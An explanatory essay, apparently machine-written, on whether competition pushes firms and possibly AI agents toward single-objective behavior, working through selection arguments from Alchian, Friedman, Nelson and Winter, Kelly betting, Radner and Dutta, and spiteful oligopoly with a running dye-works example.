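# Does competition push institutions toward pursuing a single objective?

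## The question and the argument behind it

Most institutions pursue several aims at once. The owners of a factory want profit, but its managers may also want to pay people well and keep the river clean. A general wants to win, but also to bring soldiers home and spare civilians. According to an old argument, competition forces institutions to pursue only the aim that helps them survive, because those that spend effort on anything else lose to rivals that don't. Economists have used this argument to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. More recently, people who study artificial intelligence have asked whether it also applies to AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) once they compete with each other in markets.

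### One firm under pressure

Suppose a dye works has no competitors in its region and sells dye at €10 a kilo. Materials, upkeep and wages at the going rate come to €7, and the owners need another 50 cents or they will move their money elsewhere. The remaining €2.50 is the firm's *slack*, the resources an institution can spend on other aims without endangering its survival. The managers spend €1.00 of it on better wages and 90 cents on cleaning the waste water further than the law requires, and they pass the last 60 cents to the owners. Then rivals arrive who pay the going rate and clean their waste water only as far as the law requires, and the price starts to fall.

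| Price per kilo | Slack | Better wages | Cleaner water | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10.00 | €2.50 | €1.00 | €0.90 | €0.60 |
| €9.00 | €1.50 | €0.80 | €0.70 | €0 |
| €8.00 | €0.50 | €0.30 | €0.20 | €0 |
| €7.50 | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |

At €9 and €8 the managers could have divided the money differently, but at €7.50 there is none to divide. If they keep cleaning the water as before, they fall 90 cents short on every kilo, and eventually the owners or the lenders pull out. The firm earns less profit than ever, yet its managers now have to base nearly every decision on the need to earn it.

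That last state is *single-objective behavior*, in which one aim decides nearly every choice and other aims get almost nothing when they conflict with it. *Other aims* are whatever an institution values apart from the result that competition rewards. The definition specifies conflict because pursuing the main aim can also serve other aims. If better wages reduced the cost of staff turnover by more than they added to payroll, even an owner who cared only about profit would pay them, so good wages alone are weak evidence of how many aims a firm has.

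Real firms do seem to start near the top of the table. Augier (2009), in *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School*, recounts that in 1963 Richard Cyert and James March described firms with several goals that sometimes can't be measured on a common scale. In their account, slack is one of the things that regulate a firm's search for alternatives.

### Maximizing, and looking like it

None of this shows what the managers are thinking. An *as-if maximizer* behaves as if it were maximizing a quantity, whether or not anything inside it represents or seeks that quantity. A soap bubble, for example, settles into the shape with the least surface area for its volume without trying to. An *internal maximizer* represents a goal and chooses its actions because they advance that goal.

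Evidence that firms behave as if they were maximizing is much easier to find, but it is weaker than it looks. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Herbert Simon pointed out that nobody had directly observed firms expanding output until the last unit adds as much to cost as to revenue, as the textbook profit maximizer does. The facts that economists cited in support were compatible with other ways of deciding. For example, people buy less of a good when its price rises, but Gary Becker, who was sympathetic to the standard theory, had argued in 1962 that this follows largely from how the higher price changes people's opportunities, and that many decision rules, some of them quite irrational, would produce it. Milton Friedman had defended the theory by arguing that its predictions matter and the realism of its assumptions does not. Simon replied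 that economists can observe directly how managers make decisions.

Simon himself thought managers decide by *satisficing*. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research, defines it as searching for an alternative that meets an aspiration level, without optimizing. A satisficing buyer at the dye works takes the first supplier who quotes under €3 a kilo, while a maximizing buyer keeps looking for the cheapest. The Nobel Prize press release on Simon's work described companies that look for acceptable solutions to pressing problems and may have to reach several partly contradictory goals at once.

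People often confuse how hard an institution optimizes with how many aims it has. A firm can satisfice on profit alone, and another can maximize a weighted mix of profit, wages and clean water. Satisficers and maximizers also become harder to distinguish as competition tightens. At €7.50 the only acceptable result for the dye works is the best one it can get, so a satisficer that survives there will behave just like a maximizer, and an observer could tell them apart only once the pressure eased.

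### Selection and adaptation

An industry can move from the top of the table to the bottom by two quite different routes. *Selection* is change in a population because some members survive, grow or are copied more than others. The classic statement of what it requires, by the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, has three parts, and they carry over to firms without much strain:

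- Variation: some dye works clean their water more thoroughly than others.
- Inheritance: a new plant resembles the firm that opened it, or that its founders copied, more than it resembles a plant picked at random. The resemblance can be quite loose, as Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out, so long as it beats chance.
- Unequal survival or copying: the works that clean less last longer, expand faster or attract more imitators.

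Bankruptcies alone are not enough to push an industry toward a single objective. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which one type dies of disease faster than another and nobody reproduces. The mix of types changes, but he judges that this culling is only a part of natural selection. Similarly, if ten clean dye works fail and ten people with the same ideals open new ones, the industry has as many clean works as before.

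No one has to fail, either. In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. A therefore multiplies by 2 each day and B by √2, about 1.41. From equal numbers, A outnumbers B by 32 to 1 after ten days, even though individuals of both types have the same number of offspring. A firm that spends its spare cash on new plants can likewise come to dominate an industry without driving out a neighbor that spends its cash on the river.

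*Adaptation* is change within one institution or agent, through effort, learning or imitation, without anyone being removed. Managers who see the price fall and switch off the extra filters have adapted. Scholars have long disputed whether adaptation or selection matters more for organizations. Hannan and Freeman, in *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, proposed selection as an alternative to the then-dominant adaptation view, arguing that strong inertia holds organizational structures in place. The answer affects how fast narrowing could happen and how easily it could reverse. Adaptation can spread through an industry in a season and then reverse, whereas selection happens only as fast as firms shrink, grow or die.

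Corporate takeovers can involve both replacement and adaptation. A *takeover threat* is the chance that an outsider buys enough shares to replace a firm's managers. If the outsider does so, the firm survives but its managers lose their jobs. If the managers cut costs to prevent a takeover, they have adapted.

Another distinction, which matters mostly for AI, is between *controlled selection*, where people set the criteria and decide what is copied, as in breeding, and *uncontrolled selection*, where things persist and spread without anyone choosing them. The difference matters a good deal for the question of single objectives, though Godfrey-Smith notes that the line between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. A breeder can choose gentler animals even if they are smaller, but no one sets the criteria for a market. Researchers dispute whether selection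 of AI systems is controlled or uncontrolled, since developers decide what to keep and users decide what to adopt.

### The argument, premise by premise

Armen Alchian and Friedman gave the economic version its best-known form in the early 1950s. Spelled out, and with AI agents added, the argument has five premises:

1. Competition is strong enough to matter. Institutions that do worse lose money, territory or office, and lose it soon enough to affect what they do or whether they last.
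2. Competition rewards one result, such as profit, victory or votes.
3. Pursuing that result alone wins. An institution with no other aims gets more of the result than one that has some.
4. Institutions can change in that direction, by selection or by adaptation.
5. AI agents that compete face the same conditions.

The first four premises imply that competing institutions drift toward single-objective behavior, and the fifth extends that conclusion to machines. Each premise can fail independently. Premise 1 may be false for a firm that faces little competition because it has a patent or loyal customers. Premise 2 seems likely to hold for a dye works, but less so for an army, which needs recruits, allies and government funding and may lose all three because of how it wins.

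Premise 3 is the easiest to accept too quickly. Aiming only at profit doesn't guarantee making the most of it, even though the premise sounds like a truism. Staff may work harder for a firm that plainly cares about something besides money. Trying to optimize can also be a mistake, because most business decisions of any size are made under uncertainty, where the odds aren't known. Artinger and colleagues find that satisficing can be highly effective in those conditions, though it typically does worse than optimizing under risk, where the odds are known.

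Premise 4 is about mechanism, and it can fail even where the incentive is obvious to everyone. If firms' habits are too rigid to change and new firms do not resemble the successful ones, competitive pressure has no way to affect how firms behave.

### What narrowing would look like

Observers can't see an institution's aims directly, but they can look for three changes: its members devote fewer resources to other aims, accept fewer limits on how they pursue the main one, and start pursuing a measure instead of the aim it stood for. These changes can happen separately, and each requires different evidence.

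Lower spending is the simplest to count but the hardest to interpret. The managers of the dye works care about the river as much at a price of €7.50 as they did at €10, but they have stopped paying to protect it because the money is gone. Becker's point about shoppers applies here too. When a budget shrinks, spending on something has to fall, whatever rule the spender follows. So a cut in wages or filters doesn't by itself show that anyone's values have changed. What the firm does when prices recover is a better test. If the managers lacked only spare money, they should turn the filters back on, with some delay if the firm has sold the equipment. If they have changed their minds, or new managers have arrived who never cared about the river, the extra money will go to the owners.

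A *limit on means* is a rule an institution keeps even when breaking it would help it win. Say the managers of the dye works never bribe an inspector. They may lose nothing by keeping this rule for years, so its strength is untested until a bribe would save the firm. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener distinguished between a learning machine's preference for some behavior, which leaves other behavior possible, and a constraint, which fixes the behavior rigidly. His example was a chess machine that could learn. Unless its builders put in the rules of chess as constraints, it may start doing some other task without notice. Many corporate principles that look like constraints may be preferences that firms have not yet had enough reason to override, and competition gives them more reason.

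A *measure* is a countable stand-in for success, such as quarterly earnings, enemy dead or money raised. Institutions need measures because they cannot observe something like "the health of the firm" directly. But pressure on a measure can detach it from what it stood for, an effect called Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Goodhart's own claim was that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone relies on it for control. This is narrower than the popular version, that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure, as Back of Mind's *goodhart as epistemologist* points out. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways in which this happens, and a dye company that ranks its plants by quarterly earnings could meet them all. The simplest is noise. If the measure is M = G + noise, where G is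 the true goal, the plants with the highest M are partly good and partly lucky. If quality and luck vary equally and follow bell curves, on average only half of a top plant's lead is real. The second problem is extreme values. Record earnings may come from a plant that never stops for repairs, and in that condition high earnings no longer go with good health. Third, head office can break the link by its own intervention, for instance by pulling next quarter's sales into this one, which raises the figure without improving the firm's health. Finally, a plant manager whose bonus depends on the figure may invent sales.

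When an institution's members pursue a measure, the institution's focus has narrowed, but not necessarily to what competition rewards. For example, officers who try to maximize a body count can lose the war. If premise 1 holds firmly, rivals should punish this kind of error, so if members pursue a measure instead of the aim behind it for years, that is as much a sign of weak competition as of strong competition.

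### Corporations as goal-maximizing machines

The comparison between institutions and single-minded machines is older than most of the AI research that now uses it. In the 1950s, Wiener described bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations as "machines of flesh and blood", and warned that people who hand decisions to them get answers no better than their questions. The comparison became popular again in late 2017, when the novelist Charles Stross called corporations very old and very slow AIs in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress. He had in mind the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. Stross argued that all companies, whatever they make, have the same implicit goal of bringing in revenue, because a company that makes no money goes bankrupt or a bigger one takes it over.

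That sums up premises 1 and 2. As support, Stross cited the fall in the life span of companies in the S&P 500 share index, from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20, and attributed it largely to companies taking each other over. The argument needs evidence that companies with other aims disappear sooner, but the figure shows only that companies disappear. A company may also attract a buyer because it has done well.

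The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the comparison that same winter to argue against people who worry about AI. In an essay quoted by Salon (2017), he wrote that machines lacking all insight already surround us and that "we just call them corporations". He argued that Silicon Valley was describing itself when it imagined a dangerous AI. Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that corporations and future AIs may well both be non-human optimizers, but that this likeness proves nothing about whether AI is dangerous. By the same reasoning, one could argue that fusion power will never exist because the real fusion plants are the stars. The objection is sound, and it also implies that even if corporations did turn out to be ruthless maximizers, this would not show that AI agents are maximizers too.

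It is doubtful that corporations are maximizers at all. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out that a corporation contains no representation of a quantity to maximize, that its members pursue different goals, and that an executive may pass up a gain for the company out of fear of personal liability. Some corporations act as if they wish to survive, and some act as if their executives are lazy in the face of competition. At most, then, corporations behave as if they were maximizers, and only some of the time.

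Arbital's list also suggests why the comparison is a poor guide to premise 5. Much of what restrains a corporation works on the people inside it. Even if a company would gain from murdering a rival's chief executive, the people who took the legal risk would not get all of the benefit. An AI agent has no staff who might refuse or fear prison. Limits on how it pursues its goals have to come from its training, its instructions or whoever supervises it, and the record of corporations is little evidence of how well those limits hold when a competitor is winning.

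## Why selection might favor profit maximizers

The economists' case for premises 3 and 4 began as an attempt to do without profit maximization. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, started from the fact that managers cannot foresee the results of their decisions. Each decision has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges for different decisions overlap. One plan may have a higher average profit than another but also risk a bigger loss. Nobody can say in advance which plan "maximizes profit", so telling a manager to maximize profit gives no guidance.

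### Survival without intention

Alchian proposed setting motives aside and asking which firms stay in business. Suppose thousands of travelers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, and only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving, even though none of them planned their route. If the gas stations move to another road, the remaining traffic will be on that road, even if no driver changes course.

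In his business example, wages rise, and every employer tells an interviewer that this makes no difference to how many people he hires. They may all be telling the truth. But firms that happen to use fewer workers per unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the industry ends up with fewer workers per unit of capital. Textbook economics predicts the same result from employers who calculate, but here selection produces it without any firm adapting.

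On this account, a firm needs only modest success to survive: "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success". Alchian compared it to a race, where "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". This requirement is much weaker than premise 3. Selection can remove an aim only after some competitor has dropped it. If every dye works in a region cleans its waste water and no newcomer tries to skip the cleaning, a clean firm only has to be cheaper than other clean firms.

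A firm can also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops as soon as the two players are tied. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So a firm's great age is little evidence of good policies unless one knows how many firms started out alongside it.

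### From surviving to maximizing

Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that where firms compete actively, only those that have come close to the best possible result, by skill or by luck, earn enough to survive. If so, economists could predict the industry's behavior as if every firm knew how to maximize profit (Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*).

Friedman's 1953 essay on method used this argument to defend the standard theory. He compared firms to the leaves of a tree, which are densest where the sun is, as if each leaf had worked out the best position, and to an expert billiard player, who shoots as if he knew the equations. Friedman argued that a firm whose behavior happens to match profit maximization will prosper and expand, whatever the cause of that behavior. Any other firm will lose resources and can continue only if outsiders keep putting money in. Natural selection,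 he wrote, "helps to validate the hypothesis" of profit maximization.

Friedman's argument only requires firms to act as if they maximize profit. The owner of a dye works may set prices by habit and love the river, and the argument still holds as long as her love of the river costs her nothing. If acting on it costs her money, she either stops or loses business to competitors.

Friedman put even more weight on the theory's record, since economists had assumed maximization countless times and the facts had repeatedly failed to contradict them. Becker's 1962 article, translated into Spanish as *Conducta irracional y teoría económica*, weakens that evidence. He imagined households that choose entirely at random among the things they can afford. If a thousand of them each have €20 a week to split between onions and bread, their random splits will average about €10 for onions. That buys 10 kilos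 at €1 a kilo but only 5 at €2, so demand falls as the price rises even though nobody is maximizing anything.

Becker then considered the opposite extreme, households that keep buying what they bought before if they can. He supposed that when onions become more expensive, incomes rise just enough to keep the average basket affordable. Only households that used to buy more onions than average have to change, because they still can't afford their old basket, and they will probably buy fewer onions.

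In *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), Cosma Shalizi argues that the impossibility of running losses forever constrains firms much as budgets constrain households. A higher price makes more methods of production viable, so more firms can stay in the market, and a lower price drives some out. Supply therefore rises with price however managers make decisions. Shalizi concludes that such regularities come from institutions, including these constraints, and tell us little about how anyone chooses.

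"Households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational," Becker wrote. Sundstrom (2014) warns that "rational" here means only that demand curves slope downward, not that markets give people what they want at the lowest cost. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer 2013) also insists on this distinction. According to *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois 2009), the economist Israel Kirzner doubted that Becker had derived even downward-sloping demand without rationality, because Becker still assumed that consumers take prices as given. Kirzner may be right, but Becker's arithmetic still shows that orderly markets are poor evidence that firms pursue a single objective.

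### Growth out of earnings

Friedman described a process but did not work out where it leads. Sidney Winter did so in 1964 and 1971, and again with Richard Nelson in their 1982 book. They used a retained-earnings model, in which firms expand only with profits they have kept.

1. Each firm follows a decision rule that tells it what to buy and how much to make.
2. Prices stay fixed, so each rule earns a steady rate of profit on the firm's capital.
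3. The firm puts its profit back into the business, which gives it more capital next year.
4. Capital therefore compounds. A firm that starts with K and grows at rate g has K(1 + g)^t after t years.

If firm A grows at rate a and firm B at a lower rate b, the ratio of A's capital to B's is multiplied by (1 + a)/(1 + b) every year. That number is greater than 1, so the ratio grows without limit and A's share of their joint capital approaches 100%. According to Blume and Easley, Nelson and Winter also gave all firms access to the same technology. A firm then can't make up for a poor decision rule with a better machine, and the same rule is the most profitable for every firm. Because prices are fixed, that rule stays the most profitable. In the long run the industry looks as if all its firms maximized profit.

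### Ten percent against eight

Suppose two dye companies, North and South, start with equal capital and both earn 10% a year on it. North reinvests all its profit and grows 10% a year. South spends a fifth of its profit on wages and clean water, so it grows 8%. The table shows North's share of their combined capital, and what that share would be if South spent half as much and grew 9%.

| Years | North's share if South grows 8% | North's share if South grows 9% |
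|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 55% | 52% |
| 50 | 71% | 61% |
| 100 | 86% | 71% |
| 200 | 97.5% | 86% |

Halving South's handicap roughly doubles the time North needs to reach any given share. The number of generations, here years of growth, matters as much as the size of the advantage. A 2-point advantage has hardly any effect in a decade but an overwhelming one after two centuries, which is longer than nearly any company keeps a policy. If the same growth rates applied per month instead of per year, North would reach a 97.5% share in under 17 years. We would need to measure whether real markets move capital toward more profitable firms this steadily.

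Like the slower-dividing type in Godfrey-Smith's example, South keeps growing but falls behind. After 50 years of growing at 8%, it has 47 times its original capital and spends 47 times as much on wages and clean water. But this annual spending falls as a share of the two companies' joint capital, from 1% at the start to about 0.6% after 50 years and 0.05% after 200.

The example also shows that "profit maximizer" doesn't fully describe the winner. North and South earn the same rate of profit, and North wins because it keeps all of it. South would fall behind just as fast if its owners spent their fifth on yachts, so greed in the ordinary sense of wanting money to spend is a handicap. More generally, Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, prove that when two profit maximizers have similar enough long-run returns, the one with the more patient owner survives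 and the other's share goes to zero. A patient owner can even outlast a more profitable rival whose owner takes too much money out.

### When prices move

Nelson and Winter knew that assuming fixed prices was a weakness. Prices change when firms grow, so the most profitable rule at today's prices may not be the most profitable at tomorrow's. Blume and Easley let prices change in their model, where each capitalist owns one firm, production takes a period, and nobody can borrow, so a firm buys its inputs with whatever its owner left in the business.

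The first half of Friedman's claim holds up well. If two equally patient owners have the same technology, but one maximizes profit while the other keeps falling short, the maximizer's firm never earns less and repeatedly earns more, and the other firm's share of capital shrinks toward zero. This result assumes that earnings aren't random. *Profit Maximization and The Market Selection Hypothesis* (Radner and Dutta, 1997) finds that it can reverse when they are.

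The second half, that the economy will end up where a textbook economy of maximizers would be, is false. Suppose customers want two goods together, such as dye and the fixative that makes it hold. One firm makes almost only fixative, and another makes mostly dye. After a good year, the dye maker expands and produces too much dye. Customers have little use for dye without fixative, so the price of dye collapses. The dye maker takes a large loss and shrinks, and next period there is too much fixative. In Blume and Easley's example, both firms maximize profit throughout, but if customers are unwilling enough to substitute one good for the other, these swings never die down and the economy never produces the best mix. The threshold is an elasticity of about 0.4, meaning that a 1% change in relative price shifts the proportions people buy by 0.4%.

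A second example is worse. From each unit of input, four firms make these amounts:

| Firm | Dye | Fixative |
|---|---|---|
| Dye specialist | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fixative specialist | 0.05 | 1 |
| Mixed firm, mostly dye | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Mixed firm, mostly fixative | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The mixed firms are wasteful. If the dye specialist gets 30% of the input and the fixative specialist gets 70%, together they make 0.335 of dye and 0.73 of fixative, more of both than the last firm in the table. A 90–10 split also yields more of both than the other mixed firm. Yet when customers are very unwilling to substitute one good for the other, only the mixed firms survive, probably because their more balanced output protects them from price swings. An entrepreneur who then rediscovers the dye specialist's method and enters with a third of the industry's capital loses all of it.

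Investors fix this by moving money to the right firms if they all foresee prices correctly, but then nobody funds a bad firm in the first place, so there are no bad firms for selection to remove. Investors who are wrong about prices don't necessarily go broke. In one of the paper's examples, one investor always expects the prices of an efficient market, and another always puts an eighth of his money into a plainly inferior technology. The first investor ends up with all the wealth only if he starts with more than 99.94% of it.

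These results complicate premise 3. Economists wanted selection to justify the assumption of profit maximization partly because markets full of maximizers are supposed to be efficient. In Blume and Easley's model, competition can remove every firm with other aims and still waste resources, so society may gain nothing in return for what it loses when firms narrow their aims.

### Do firms inherit anything?

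Edith Penrose was an early critic of the whole comparison with biology. In *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952), she argued that people run firms deliberately and can change both the firm and its surroundings, so a theory that leaves out their motives misses much of what needs explaining. She also pointed out that animals compete because they have more young than the land can feed, whereas new firms appear because somebody hopes to make money. Without that hope, there may never be enough rivals to force any firm out of business.

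Defenders can answer the first complaint easily. Alchian started with random behavior as an extreme case, then added foresight, imitation and trial and error. Compounding also applies to savings accounts, so it is not a specifically biological idea. The point about rivals is harder to dismiss, but conceding it weakens the argument only a little. The claim then becomes that *some* people must enter markets for profit, and that their presence makes other aims expensive for everyone else.

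Winter had a more basic reservation. Friedman had allowed that habit or pure chance might determine what a firm does, but selection has no lasting effect on firms that act by pure chance. Suppose a dye works sets its output each year by rolling dice. One year the roll happens to be the most profitable choice, and the firm earns well and expands. The next year it rolls again, on a larger scale. The dice now control more capital, but the industry is no closer to maximizing profit. Selection needs more than Lewontin's inheritance condition to move the industry in that direction. A firm also has to keep behaving in the way that made it grow. Even a steady habit may not be enough, since one that was ideal when dye sold for €10 a kilo can be ruinous at €8.

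Alchian suggested that imitation plays the role of inheritance. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and he thought that conventional markups and accounting ratios were copies of past successes that had become rules. But imitators can't easily tell what caused the success. If the most profitable dye works saves money by not using filters and also has a company choir, some rivals will start a choir in the mistaken belief that it contributes to the profits.

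Another defense of the selection argument assumes that firms' behavior is stable. In *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, Luo (2009) models firms that enter an industry one at a time, each with a randomly drawn output that it can never change, and leave when their accumulated losses exceed their profits. When each firm is tiny relative to the market and entry is cheap, the firms that survive long enough are almost certain to be producing close to their profit-maximizing output. Survivors also need the best technology and the most favorable demand, so some firms that produce exactly the right output still fail. The result depends on output being fixed, which is Winter's condition. On this account, the inertia that Hannan and Freeman saw in organizations allows selection to work on firms because it keeps them from adapting.

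## When selection favors something other than a profit maximizer

In the retained-earnings model, every decision rule earns a steady return and no firm affects another, so the most profitable rule always wins. Actual earnings rise and fall, and large firms respond to what their rivals do. Either fact alone can give the advantage to a firm that doesn't maximize profit.

### How much to stake

Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. Each euro bet on heads returns €1.20 on average, so a gambler who wants the highest expected wealth stakes everything every time. After ten rounds, this gambler's expected wealth is about 6.2 times the starting sum, but the gambler has a 1-in-165 chance of holding 1,024 times that sum and otherwise has nothing. Blume (2011) calculates in *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets* that someone who stakes everything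 once a day on a coin that wins two times in three has less than a two-in-a-billion chance of having any money left after 50 days.

A gambler who stakes a fixed fraction f of current wealth multiplies it by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. If each bet has a 60% chance of winning, wealth over many rounds typically changes by a factor of (1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4 per round. That factor is largest at f = 0.2, where wealth grows about 2% a round. John Kelly of Bell Labs published the general rule for even odds in the 1950s, which is staking a fraction 2p − 1 of wealth, where p is the chance of winning. The table shows wealth after 100 rounds as a multiple of the starting sum.

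| Share staked | Average wealth | Typical (median) wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 50 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2,200 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 83 million | 0 |

The average keeps rising with the stake because a few extremely lucky gamblers raise it. Almost everyone who stakes 40% does worse than the average, and most lose money even though the bet favors them.

People don't find the 20% rule easily. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on this coin, with winnings capped at $250. Eighteen of them bet everything on a single flip at some point, and 28% went bust. Only 21% reached the cap, though the researchers' simulations suggested that 95% would have reached it by steadily betting 10% to 20% of their money on each flip.

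In 1992 Blume and Easley applied Kelly's rule to asset markets. Prices take the place of odds there and depend on what everyone else buys, but selection still favors the investor whose share of total wealth has the highest expected growth rate. If one investor's rule produces a higher rate than all the others, that investor eventually owns everything. The winner behaves like someone who maximizes the logarithm of wealth, for whom every doubling is worth the same and losing everything is infinitely bad. An investor who rationally pursues some other goal can lose to one whose rule doesn't fit any rational goal.

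Their later work limits this result. If investors choose how much to save as well as what to buy, and can trade claims on every possible future event, then survival depends on patience and accurate beliefs, not on attitudes to risk. Real markets don't offer claims on every event, so even an investor with accurate beliefs may not survive. If optimists bid up asset prices, for example, a better-informed investor may sensibly save less and spend more now, and so gradually lose wealth.

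### Why a profit maximizer runs out of money

Radner and Dutta study the same danger in firms. In their model, a firm's earnings fluctuate at random. The firm adds them to a reserve, pays some of the reserve to investors, and fails if the reserve reaches zero. They define profit as the expected value of these payments, with later payments discounted. They considered using earnings instead, but a firm maximizes its earnings by never paying its investors, and investors want to be paid.

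A firm that maximizes profit in this sense is certain to fail:

1. An extra euro in the reserve may prevent ruin, but it is worth less the larger the reserve already is.
2. At some level, b*, an extra euro in the reserve is worth exactly one euro to the owners. Above that level they would rather have the cash.
3. The firm therefore pays out nothing while its reserve is below b* and everything above b*.
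4. Since the reserve never grows past b*, there is always some chance that a run of losses will wipe it out before it refills. The firm faces that chance over and over, and sooner or later the run comes.

Suppose a dye works earns €1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of €2 million, and its owners discount the future at 5% a year. Radner and Dutta's formulas put b* at about €8.4 million. Starting from a full reserve, the firm lasts 120 years on average. If its managers instead start with the same reserve but pay out a flat €500,000 a year, the firm has an 88% chance of never failing. The formula for this chance is 1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s), where m is average earnings, w the yearly payout, y the starting reserve and s the variance of earnings. The reserve tends to grow, so ruin becomes less likely over time.

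This safety more than halves the firm's value to its owners, from €20 million for the maximizing firm to a little over €9 million for the cautious one. Investors in the model require only the market rate of return, so a founder with an unusually productive business can pay them that rate and leave the surplus in the reserve. Only the least productive firms that still get funding have to maximize profit to get it. Because some of the other firms can last forever and no maximizer can, after long enough nearly all surviving firms are non-maximizers, even if new maximizers keep arriving.

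The theorem's weak point is the time it requires. Most companies would be satisfied with a life expectancy of 120 years. Greater risk shortens it considerably. If the standard deviation of the firm's earnings were €3 million, the maximizer would last only about 48 years on average, even though it would hold a reserve of up to €12 million. Even so, markets may change many times before an industry reaches the outcome the theorem describes.

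Radner and Dutta discuss several other ways this result could fail. Investors might refill an empty reserve, but they eventually stop if each rescue costs more than the last. If anyone could copy the most productive business instantly and without limit, investors would fund only maximizers, and Friedman would be right. The threat of a takeover also works against cautious managers, because a large cash reserve gives an outsider a reason to buy the firm and pay the cash out.

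Whether competition appears to favor profit maximizers also depends on whether one counts firms or wealth. Radner and Dutta mention a model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which firms that only try to survive become the majority, while the few remaining profit maximizers end up with most of the wealth.

### Hurting a rival more than yourself

Suppose two dye works sell the same dye. The price in euros is 15 minus their total output, and each unit costs €3 to make. If both sell 4 units, the price is €7 and each earns €16. Neither can earn more by changing its output alone, so two profit maximizers would keep selling 4 units each. If one sells 5 instead, the price drops to €6. It then earns €15, which is €1 less than before, while its rival earns €12, which is €4 less.

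In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer (1989) calls this behavior spiteful and shows that it undermines Friedman's conjecture wherever firms have market power. The spiteful firm is less likely to survive than if it had maximized profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors.

Spite stops giving either firm an advantage once both sell 6. If the rival also moves to 5, both earn 10, and either can pull ahead again by selling 6, which earns it 6 while the other earns 5. When both sell 6, the price equals the cost and neither earns anything. A firm that then sells 7 loses 7 while its rival loses 6, and one that cuts back to 5 earns 5 while its rival earns 6.

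This can happen without any spite. *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) models firms that copy the output of whichever firm earned most and occasionally try something at random. If one dye works happens to raise output from 4 to 5, it earns more than the other, which then copies it. If it happens to cut output from 5 back to 4, it earns 12 while the other earns 15, so it returns to 5. Output therefore rises until price equals cost, as textbooks predict for a market with a great many firms, and both firms' profits fall to zero even though each kept copying the more profitable one.

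Imitation may be a poor stand-in for selection, though. Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen (2006) point out in *Economic Darwinism* that a company that fires its manager doesn't get a clone of a more successful one. They therefore let an arbitrary newcomer replace the worst performer, and still find that, in a large class of games, firms end up behaving as if each maximized the gap between its own profit and that of its worst-off rival. This is an as-if argument like Friedman's, but with a different quantity being maximized. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extends the imitation result to other settings, including common resources. For example, fishing crews that copy whoever earns most would overfish.

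*Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) shows that the proof that imitation leads firms to the competitive outcome fails if their costs differ even slightly, because the market then keeps returning to every outcome in which all firms do the same thing. But in the paper's experiments, which looked for this failure, the competitive outcome still predicted behavior well.

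A more serious limit is that spite helps a firm survive only if survival depends on how it compares with its rivals. If lenders close any dye works that earns less than 14, the spiteful firm, with 15, survives and its rival, with 12, does not. If they require 16, the spiteful firm has ruined itself too. Spite also requires market power, since one dye works among a hundred of equal size can hardly move the price.

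### The value of a known motive

*Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers 1985) describes a monopolist facing a rival that is deciding whether to enter the market. Once the rival enters, the monopolist earns more by sharing the market than by starting a price war. The rival knows this, so it enters. If the monopolist's managers had a reputation for fighting at any cost, the rival would stay out, and the firm would keep its monopoly profit without a fight. Vickers quotes Thomas Schelling, a theorist of conflict, applying the same logic to cases such as using sadists to collect extortion money.

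A manager who cares only about revenue has a similar effect. In the dye market, a profit maximizer whose rival sells q will sell (12 − q)/2. A revenue maximizer ignores the cost of production and sells (15 − q)/2. If one firm of each type competes, these formulas together imply that the revenue maximizer sells 6 and the profit maximizer sells 3. The price is then €6, and the revenue maximizer earns a profit of 18 while the profit maximizer earns 9. Two revenue maximizers sell 5 each at a price of €5. The table shows one firm's profit in every case.

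| | Rival pursues profit | Rival pursues revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pursues profit | 16 | 9 |
| Firm pursues revenue | 18 | 10 |

A firm earns more profit by pursuing revenue, whatever its rival does. It earns 18 instead of 16 if the rival pursues profit, and 10 instead of 9 if the rival pursues revenue. But if both firms pursue revenue, each earns 10, less than the 16 each would earn if both pursued profit.

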